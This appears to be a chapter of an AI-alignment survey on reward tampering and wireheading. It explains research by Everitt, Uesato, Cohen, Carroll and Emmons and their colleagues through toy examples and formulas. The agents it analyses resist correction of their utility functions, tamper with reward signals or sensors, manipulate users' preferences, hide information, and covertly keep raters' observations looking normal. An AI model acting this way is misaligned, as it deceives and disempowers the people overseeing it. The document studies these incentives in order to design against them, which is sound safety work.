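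Suppose the blackboard robot counts primes, has ten steps left and writes a prime 70% of the time. While writing its first number, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 at every step, after which it would stop writing. Leaving out the discount, the three versions of the robot would value this as follows:

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
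| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | 7 | 0.7 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its function because it judges each future step by the function it will have then. The ignorant robot uses its present function but assumes that it will keep writing primes whatever it does to its program, so it is indifferent to changing the program and may damage itself by accident. The realistic robot foresees that it would stop writing primes if it replaced its function, so it keeps the one it has.

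Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. Their theorem for realistic agents drops Hibbard's condition that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it adopts will perform as well under the original utility function as its first policy would have. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

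However, a realistic agent resists correction. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it has reason to stop them from replacing that function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent has reason to remove its ability to learn. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

The theorem does not cover tampering with the agent's input, so a realistic reward-seeking agent may still alter the chess program to send a high reward after every move.

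### Judging the future by the present reward function

To remove the incentive to tamper, the agent has to stop choosing actions by the reward it will receive. Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that has access to the program that computes its reward. The agent predicts future states of the world and evaluates them with the program's current version. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on machines that can rewrite any part of their own code.

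Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t*, and Θₜ the version of the reward program running at that step. A standard agent at step *k* maximizes the sum on the left, and the redesigned agent maximizes the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues analyze the change with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it adds up, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

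In the standard agent's diagram, two paths lead from its first action, *A*₁, to its next reward, *R*₂:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

Along the left path, the agent changes the world and the program rewards the new state, which is how designers want the agent to earn its reward. Along the right path, the agent changes the program itself.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The reward program Θ₂ lies on such a path, so the standard agent may have an incentive to tamper with it. The path doesn't guarantee that incentive, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the program already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

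In the redesigned agent's diagram, the arrow into *R*₂ comes from Θ₁ instead of Θ₂. Θ₁ was already in place before the agent acted, so no action can change it, and the path on the right disappears. But a longer path still runs through Θ₂:

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$$

The new program will guide the agent's second action, but the agent judges the resulting world by its present program. An agent that now gets reward for rocks might carry rocks to a goal, receive a new program that rewards diamonds, and have to carry the rocks away again.

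One version of the realistic agent plans for changes to its program. It has reason to prevent them, so that its later actions serve its present program. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if its present program would guide all its later actions. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to *A*₂ in the diagram of its plan, so the agent has no reason to change the program or protect it from change.

Both conclusions assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Both also assume that the program evaluates states of the world without taking its own later versions into account. The conclusion about the agent that plans for changes further assumes that the program carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, that agent might change the program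 to learn something from the user's reaction.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate these designs with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

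The designers intend θ_diamond to be 1 and θ_rock to be −1, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user's tile, she corrects both numbers. Two other tiles let the agent itself switch either number between −1 and 1.

The example is a piece of reasoning about what optimal agents would do, with no results from trained agents. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Once each agent has finished moving things, the rewards per step are:

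| Agent | What it does | Reward by the program it ends up with | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Present program, plans for changes | Avoids the user and the switches and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present program, ignores changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that plans for changes has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it serves the designers' goal less well than the standard agent does, because it protects a reward program that was wrong from the beginning. The agent that ignores changes does what the designers wanted, but partly because the user is in its path. If she stood in a far corner, it would have no incentive to visit her and might go on collecting rocks.

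Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether designers care more about protecting the program from accidents or about being able to correct it. Common training methods may already favor one or the other. SARSA, which learns an action's value partly from the action the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that plan for changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may produce agents that ignore them.

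### Learning a reward the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores changes accepts correction but doesn't prepare for it. The same paper describes two designs for agents that do prepare. Both are based on uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent can learn what its goal is but cannot change it.

In direct learning, the agent's reward depends on the intended reward function, Θ*, which it never observes. The user's corrections are data about Θ*. These data affect the agent's reward only through its own later actions, so its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. On the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. If the grid also contained a source that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would disregard data from it.

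The agent needs a rule that gives the probability of each correction under each possible Θ*. The designers have to write this rule, because the agent never observes Θ* and so can't learn the rule from experience. They could assume that the user acts more or less rationally, as in an assistance game, but data the agent has tampered with may not look like it came from a rational user. If the rule is wrong, the agent may treat a real correction as uninformative.

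Programmers could also ruin the design by taking a natural shortcut: evaluating plans with a best guess at Θ* from the data so far. The agent would then ignore later changes and have no reason to seek out the user. To evaluate a plan correctly, the agent must account for what it would learn while carrying it out.

The other design uses a counterfactual, a prediction about what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. The designers choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if it had followed that policy, and judges its real plans by that function. On the grid, it predicts that she would have chosen to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond even if it never goes to her. Manipulating her would gain it nothing, because the function depends on what she would have done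 if the agent had followed the fixed policy.

Everitt and colleagues argue that this avoids having to write the rule by hand. If the user reacts the same way in both versions of events, the agent can learn from experience how she would have reacted. But it may ignore a correction she makes in reality and would not have made under the harmless policy. Both designs can also need a lot of computation, and neither removes the incentive to get information by unpleasant means. For example, an agent could forcefully interrogate the user to find out sooner what she wants.

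One proposal combines an uninfluenceable learner with indifference to changes in the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop her.

### False inputs to an honest program

A correct reward program will still give the wrong reward if it receives false data. In another version of the grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent and the program see only four nearby tiles. The agent can step on special tiles to add fake diamonds to this view, and they stay in view as it moves. A standard agent covers the whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

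The reward program could prevent this by checking the agent's whole history of actions and observations. On this grid, it could give reward only if the agent moved up once, moved right once and then stopped. A suitable reward program therefore exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, but programming that course of action directly would usually be easier.

A more practical solution builds on Hibbard's idea of applying utility to a model of the world. The reward program reads the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image, so the agent earns nothing for a diamond it knows is fake. However, different models can store the same belief differently. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first model would then reward the retrained model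 for the opposite of what it should.

An agent that plans for changes to its model has reason to preserve the old model, even if the new one would be better. Ignoring those changes removes that reason, provided that the reward program is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The program must still be able to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal how the task is going.

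### When every reward may be corrupt

The designs so far change how the agent evaluates plans. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues instead asked what an agent could learn from a reward signal that might be wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. For the robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower, the corruption function in the shower turns every true reward into 1. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

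If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. Two worlds that fit these observations are:

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0.6 |
| True reward if the shower is corrupt | 0 | 0.6 |
| True reward in the mirror-image world | 1 | 0.4 |

Each room's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the robot averages 0.5 per step over the pair wherever it spends its time. Every possible world has a mirror image like this, with the same observations. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

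They then make the problem easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, they construct worlds in which a reward seeker and an agent that tries to maximize true reward both do almost as badly as possible. With 100 potentially corrupt states, each agent can lose 0.99 reward per step in the long run.

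This is a problem for value learners, because the agent that maximizes true reward is a value learner. If it can't tell which states are corrupt, it prefers whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and it stays in a corrupt state if it finds that reward there.

### Feedback about other states

The robot cannot detect the fault in the shower because it learns about the shower's reward only while it is there, through the sensor that the shower has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled feedback" for feedback that lets an agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. With this feedback, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

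Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of them is corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. A standard agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about both rooms' rewards in each room. If it receives "0 and 1" in both places, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

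In general, suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the agent can travel between any two states. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, it can get feedback about that state from at least one of these sources:

- a state that the designers know to be free of corruption
- more than 2*q* different states

With more than 2*q* sources, the majority must be right, because at most *q* of them can be wrong. The agent that maximizes true reward then learns the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

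Standard reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns values from stories could meet them, since it may hear about any situation in many different places. So could an agent that receives careful human evaluations of other situations whenever it is back in a safe laboratory.

An assistance-game robot may still misjudge what a person wants, because her actions mostly reveal what she thinks of states she can soon reach. In one of the paper's examples, the robot always sees a person trying to stay in a certain state, but she leaves half the time. She may be trying to stay and failing half the time, or trying to leave and succeeding half the time while the robot misreads her action. If she is trying to leave but the robot thinks its reading is more likely to be accurate than corrupted, it stays where she doesn't want to be. Everitt and colleagues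 add that such an example is much harder to construct than one for a standard agent, so assistance-game robots may be less vulnerable.

The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor better than a mistaken person, because an operator who believes that 91 is prime will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is.

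Where decoupled feedback is unavailable, the paper suggests that an agent could choose at random among many states with high observed rewards, instead of going to the one with the highest. In the simple case where the agent can stay in any state it likes, if 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, a suitable threshold for what counts as high limits its average regret to about 0.06. The random choice makes the agent unlikely to end up in a corrupt state, though it doesn't make corrupt rewards any less attractive to the agent. However, the agent no longer reliably reaches the best state, even when the reward signal is accurate.

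### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapts decoupled feedback to the training of neural networks. At each step, the agent's policy selects two actions independently. The agent takes one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts the policy using only the supervisor's approval of the action the agent asked about.

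Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for writing a prime and 0 for jamming the button, and a jam adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. A standard agent receives 1 for writing and 10 for jamming, so training makes it jam. Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has a 50% chance of jamming the button at that step, which adds an average of 5 to the feedback.

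| Action | Feedback in standard training | Average feedback in decoupled training |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prime | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Jam the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Decoupled training therefore favors writing, by the same margin as an honest signal. The proof has the same structure. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) the supervisor's true approval of it, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. Training moves the policy in proportion to the feedback multiplied by ∇log π(*k*), the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. On average this is

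$$E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]=E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)]+E[c]\,E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The second term splits into a product of two averages because the action taken, which determines *c*, is independent of *k*. The average of ∇log π(*k*) is always zero, so tampering doesn't change the average update.

The supervisor doesn't need to recognize tampering for this to work, but she must be able to judge an action by its long-term consequences, because the agent maximizes her approval one step at a time. The proof also requires tampering to add the same amount whatever the agent asks about, so it doesn't cover a jam that fixes the cell at 1. If each jam lasted one step, the agent in the example would average 1 when asking about writing and 0.5 when asking about jamming, so training would still favor writing, though by a smaller margin. If the jam were permanent, the agent would learn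 nothing more. If tampering made the supervisor approve of jamming in particular, training could reinforce jamming.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Agents trained the standard way learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed well at the task. The supervisor was a program whose approval already reflected long-term consequences, so the experiments did not test whether people could give such approval. A version based on Q-learning must also correct for asking the supervisor about some actions more often than others, or training can converge on tampering.

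### Which designs are value learners

The agents that judge plans by their present reward program are reward seekers with a changed objective. They maximize the score that the present program would give, instead of the signal that will arrive. They have no uncertainty about which program is right and do not treat the signal as evidence. Letting the program read the agent's beliefs changes the program's input but does not make the agent a value learner. The agent that chooses at random among high rewards is still a reward seeker, though a less thorough one. Decoupled approval also belongs in this group, since it trains a policy to maximize approval without giving the policy any beliefs about what the supervisor wants.

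The consistency-preserving agent and the direct learner are value learners because both treat what they observe as evidence about an unknown utility function. The counterfactual design is an unusual value learner because it is uncertain about the utility function the user would have installed, which may differ from what she wants. The agent that maximizes true reward has the same aim with or without decoupled feedback, so it is a value learner in both cases, but it needs decoupled feedback to learn that the shower's reward is false.

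## When the human is part of the channel

People often describe a value learner's goal as doing what humans want. This description is clear enough for the blackboard robot, whose operator wants primes regardless of what happens to her button. It is less clear when the operator herself counts as part of the reward channel, because the robot learns about her wishes only through signals, and its actions can change both what she wishes for and what she sees.

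### A bridge or a labeled bridge

Suppose designers want a robot to build bridges. They ask people to label examples as "bridge" or "not a bridge" and train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases in the same way. If the classifier is applied to camera images, the robot can get a "bridge" label by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Hibbard's proposal prevents this by applying the classifier to the robot's model of the world, which would contain a screen and no bridge.

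But we can't tell from the labels which concept the classifier has learned. It might be "a structure that carries people over a gap", or it might be "one of the situations that people labeled 'bridge' for this robot". The second concept always fits the examples at least as well as the first, which is the intended one, and it fits better if the labelers made mistakes. If three labels in a thousand are wrong, the intended concept matches 997 of them, while the second matches all 1,000. More negative examples would not help, because only a case labeled both "bridge" and "not a bridge" could rule out the second concept.

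Alignment researchers distinguish an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. AIXI and other reward-seeking agents have the easy problem, which designers can avoid by having the agent judge plans with its current utility function. The hard problem arises when that function has to represent human wishes. "How much the person likes the plan" must refer to something, perhaps a button press, a sentence or a state of the person's brain, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever it refers to.

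One promising reply is to ask people about imaginary cases as well as real ones. In a world with rivers but no labelers, a stone arch over a river is a bridge by the intended concept but not by its rival. However, the agent would have to present these cases in terms people understand, and its designers may be unable to read the representations it has learned. The answers also wouldn't rule out another rival concept, "whatever people would call a bridge if somebody asked them." This concept agrees with every answer people give, and an agent that learned it would have a reason to change what people would call a bridge.

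### The magic box

Rewards are ambiguous in the same way. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may take a large reward to mean that sending the reward pleased us, and that no observation can refute this interpretation.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview by Hear This Idea, Cohen introduces the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes any worry about people misjudging what is good. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

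Two models fit everything the agent has observed. In the box model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the camera model, it is the number in front of the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two models make identical predictions, so further observations can't change their relative probability.

The agent could tell the two models apart by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box reads 0.6 while the agent works honestly, and the test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the card works, the agent can leave it there and collect 1 at every later step. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to work. With 1,000 steps left and a 1% probability assigned to the camera model, the expected total reward is 600 for honest work and 0.99 × 999 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 999, or about 603, for testing.

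| Steps left | Testing pays if the camera model's probability is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% |

A reward-seeking agent that runs the test will find that the card works, because its reward comes through the camera. The box model predicted 0.6 and the agent received 1, so Bayesian updating favors the camera model. The agent is right about the source of its reward but fails to treat the reward as a message about something else.

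### Six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions one at a time in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

To arrive at the camera model, the agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human would. Cohen expects this of any sufficiently advanced agent, since it could hardly outperform a human therapist without guessing well at the causes of a patient's depression. The main objection is that a trained agent may never form hypotheses about the source of its reward, because it isn't pursuing reward. A chess program, for example, can collect reward at a superhuman rate just by trying to win. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must find out what produces the score in each game and then do that, which he regards as deliberately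 optimizing reward. Critics answer that an agent can understand a source of reward without pursuing it, just as a monk can know that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still refuse them. This is a good reason for doubt about trained systems, whose goals are unknown, but not about an agent that maximizes reward by definition.

The argument also assumes that the agent explores rationally, running a test when it expects to gain more from it than it loses. Designers could deliberately build an agent that violates this assumption. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent, which judges its plans by the most pessimistic model it considers plausible and so may decline a test that a neutral agent would run. A quantilizer might also violate the assumption, because it picks at random from the better actions that a trusted policy, such as an imitation of a human, might take. Cohen worries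 that quantilizing would keep the agent from achieving much.

A strong enough bias against the camera model would have the same effect as pessimism, so the argument assumes that the agent has no such bias. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards probably has one. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and the memory cell that records the result. Under AIXI's weighting, twenty extra bits would make the camera model about a million times less probable, and an agent with a million steps left would not test it. But an agent that does useful work in the real world needs a model of that world anyway, and that model will probably already contain cameras and computers, so the camera model takes few extra bits to describe.

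The test must also require only a small sacrifice, according to both models. Cohen points out that the sacrifice needed to get anything is the smallest one that would get it. Anyone who claims that testing requires a large sacrifice must therefore rule out every test that requires a small one, including tests that only a very advanced agent would think of. The most direct way to break the assumption that the sacrifice is small is to make the agent myopic, so that it cares only about the next few steps. As the table shows, an agent with ten steps left needs a far higher probability for testing to be worthwhile than one with a million.

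Even a successful test is useless if the agent can't control the camera for long. Cohen and his co-authors assume that an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve something if nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules it out. Cohen makes an exception for a design in which the agent and a human operator stay sealed in a room for a whole training episode, and any attempt to open the room ends the episode. He thinks designers could plausibly prove that such an agent cannot interfere with its reward, but doubts that many would take the trouble.

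The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. Here the opponents are people trying to take back control of the camera, and the agent competes with them for resources and infrastructure. Cohen does not make this claim about "merely Einstein-level agents".

In a popular article for The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. In his essay, Cohen puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 39% or more, because his credences in the various ways to survive add up to 61%. However, he gives only a 10% chance that at least one assumption will fail for every dangerously advanced agent that careless developers build. He describes his estimates as biased towards optimism, and they do not follow from the paper's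 argument. A critic objected that the assumptions lead to interference with the reward but not obviously to catastrophe. Whether interference leads to catastrophe depends on the agent's horizon and its alternatives, as the dispute over the spaceship showed.

### From rewards to human actions

Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to agents that approximately solve assistance games. In the exact game, the robot observes the human's action directly, but a real robot observes a recording and has to learn how it relates to what she wants. It could hypothesize that she acts to get what she wants, or that "what she wants" is whatever would best explain the keystrokes in a log file. Under the second hypothesis, a robot that can edit the file could give itself an easy goal, as a riggable learner does. Cohen writes in an essay that the form of the information hardly matters, because an agent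 that must learn how the world works has to consider models in which its goal is to control the process that delivers that information.

Cohen thinks that collecting richer information does not remove the problem. If people also rate imaginary histories, the agent can learn the value of things it has never done, but the raters see only its actions and observations in each history. If the agent covertly starts helper programs that keep its observations looking normal, the raters cannot be expected to notice. The goal that best fits their ratings is then to produce histories that look good to a rater, which gives the agent a reason to arrange its own observations. Cohen also rejects the proposal to have the reward program read the agent's beliefs, because he thinks this would need a perfect, hand-built model of the world.

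The ambiguity affects the two kinds of agent differently. For a value learner, the box and camera models become two utility functions. One measures how good the world is, and the other measures how high the reading is, like the function Everitt and Hutter warned about. Holding up the card cannot show which is right. Suppose a value learner gives the reading a weight of 1%, has 1,000 steps left and can tape the card in place in one step. Taping the card is worth about 603 and leaving the camera alone 600, the same as for the reward-seeking agent. But when the card works, the reward seeker has no further reason to improve the world, while the value learner goes back to improving it because it still gives the state of the world a weight of 99%.

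This is better for people, though they can no longer use the camera, and the value learner has some reason to stop them from removing the card. It would lose its reason to tape the card if it expected the camera to teach it enough about their wishes.

### A button that rewrites brains

An agent can also change what people want, and then it doesn't need to fake any evidence. *Value learners & wireheading* tests whether an agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. One example is a program that flags handwritten 9s. People tell the program which flags were right, and it updates its utility function accordingly. If it judges actions by the function it expects to have later, it is harmless only because it has no such button. Pressing one would have positive expected utility, because the rewritten people would approve of every flag.

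A greedy program, which does whatever scores highest now, passes the test. But it doesn't plan, so all of its intelligence has to go into judging the present moment. The post also suggests letting the program plan with a model in which its actions don't affect how people update its utility function. The program would then have no reason to press the button, though it would still have reason to learn, for example by playing practice rounds that don't count. The post compares using this deliberately false model to doublethink. A program that ignores its influence on people when it plans can also influence them by accident.

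### Which wishes count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's wishes an agent should serve when those wishes change. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction might try to change her mind itself. Soothing her worries about her health could make her easier to satisfy than encouraging her to eat vegetables would, and she would end up sincerely content.

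In an assistance game, the parameter θ that describes what the human wants never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and they let it include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. An action *a* in world state *s* leads to a new state of the world and a new state of the person, with probability *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*). Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. To add up the rewards, designers must decide which θ does the evaluating:

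$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The sum on the left uses the person's evaluation at each moment, the middle one uses her evaluation at the start, and the one on the right uses her evaluation at the end.

Their main test case is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Once the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at 100. Doing nothing is always rated 0. Showing him the theories for five steps totals −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 if each step is scored by his evaluation at that moment, −500 if every step is scored by his initial evaluation, and 500 if every step is scored by his final one.

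Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of counting preferences. For the Bob of today, they have the following results:

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Best plan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Convert him, given at least three steps | Rewards influence whenever later gains exceed the initial objection |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Convert him, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
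| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | What Bob's would have been by then without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping him to develop better wishes, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but his wishes must develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing | Often permits nothing except inaction |
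| Myopic reward | Bob's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Limits planning, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | That of a version of Bob chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still influence him |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of Bob the system could bring about | Do nothing | May permit only inaction when the versions disagree |

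The initial-reward objective can hold people to views they no longer have, although it looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing an evaluation that no longer counts. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him back. Serving a person's initial wishes can also turn the person against them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because that is what he would have wanted on the first day.

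These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Language models learn from people's comparisons of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward. They suggest this may help explain why such models flatter people or hide information from them. The match is loose, since raters usually spend a few minutes with an answer, and few answers change what they value.

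Long and short horizons can both create bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a person can change only once and irreversibly, real-time reward gives the system an incentive to make the change if the horizon is long enough and the changed person would be easier to satisfy. The person's initial objection lowers the reward only once, like the step the robot spends jamming its button. A short horizon removes this incentive, but a recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, because users lose trust in its recommendations only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

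The ParetoUD objective is the most careful reply that Carroll and colleagues offer. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better for some versions of the person without being made worse for others. This allows a tutor to change a pupil's tastes if the pupil would welcome the change both before and after it. It doesn't allow Bob's system to act, because the two versions of Bob disagree.

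That is the right result for conspiracy theories, but the mathematics would be the same if the system offered music lessons that Bob dreaded until he came to love them. Many people would want the system to offer those lessons. A rule based only on the numbers cannot treat the two cases differently, so designers have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

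### When an assistant hides information

Even a person whose wishes never change bases her judgments on what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. The assistant has exactly the same goals as the human, so it never hides anything for purposes of its own.

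An assistant's action counts as interfering with observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state of the world could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it.

In the simplest case, the assistant does best by being open. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine where logging is initially off, and the installation works half the time. The human can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant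 therefore switches the log on, which reveals its own failures. An assistant trained on her ratings might leave the log off, because error messages lower ratings. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

The result changes when the assistant has private knowledge. The human asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones won't work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose the list has six versions and two would work. If she sees all six, she picks a working version a third of the time. If the assistant hides the four that won't work, she always picks a working one. Every optimal strategy in this game involves hiding something, and she doesn't need to know that the assistant is hiding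 anything, because she can pick from the list she sees.

If she does know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, accounting for what the human can infer from the assistant's usual behavior. They prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference in this sense. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes, which is why they avoid the word "deception".

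Other cases are harder to defend. In one, the human is choosing between two computers. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors and slightly about which company made its main chip. Neither computer has graphics processors, but the assistant makes one look as if it does, watches which one she picks, and uses what it learns when it later chooses for her. If the right type of computer is worth 10 to her and the right brand of chip 1, she loses at most 1 now, and the expected value of the later choice rises from 5 to 10. She comes out ahead, but she made her choice based on a false description.

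An assistant may also hide information because people make mistakes. In another example, a command has two options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary identifies only the better option, so the human expects that option to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that the human errs more often when the options are close in value, using the same kind of formula as in the off-switch game.

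| What she reads | Chance of picking the better option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better option worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better option worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of both cases | 87% | 3.86 |

The assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary. This result depends heavily on the model of human error, since someone who had read that option 1 was better would be unlikely to pick option 2 more often after learning that option 1 was only a little better. Still, the example captures a familiar reason for leaving out details.

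Hiding information always risks destroying something useful. Emmons and colleagues study this with a game in which each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one of the numbers for each product, the assistant may see the other, and the assistant can make products unattractive to her by hiding their numbers. With two products, a human who makes no mistakes and is left alone chooses a product worth 1.167 on average. If the assistant knows its number for only one product and always hides the less promising product, the average falls to 1.125. If it knows its numbers for both, the average is 1.167, the same as when she is left alone, and she does better with the assistant than alone if she makes mistakes. This fits their experimental finding that more private information gives an assistant a stronger incentive to interfere.

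The most direct remedy is to let the human and the assistant communicate. If each can send the other unlimited messages, some optimal solution involves no interference, even if the human takes everything she sees at face value. But messages take time to read, and she may not understand what the assistant knows, so an overseer who discovers that an assistant has hidden something can't conclude that it has bad goals. She also can't assume that its intentions are good, because a robot that hangs a card in front of the blackboard to earn an undeserved press also changes what its operator sees.

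### Approving one action at a time

Approval-directed agents avoid some of these incentives by giving up long-term planning. Such an agent picks the action that a human would rate most highly, and it does not plan to raise later ratings. The blackboard robot would have no reason to jam the button now to gain approval fifty steps later, or to spend a week making the operator easier to please.

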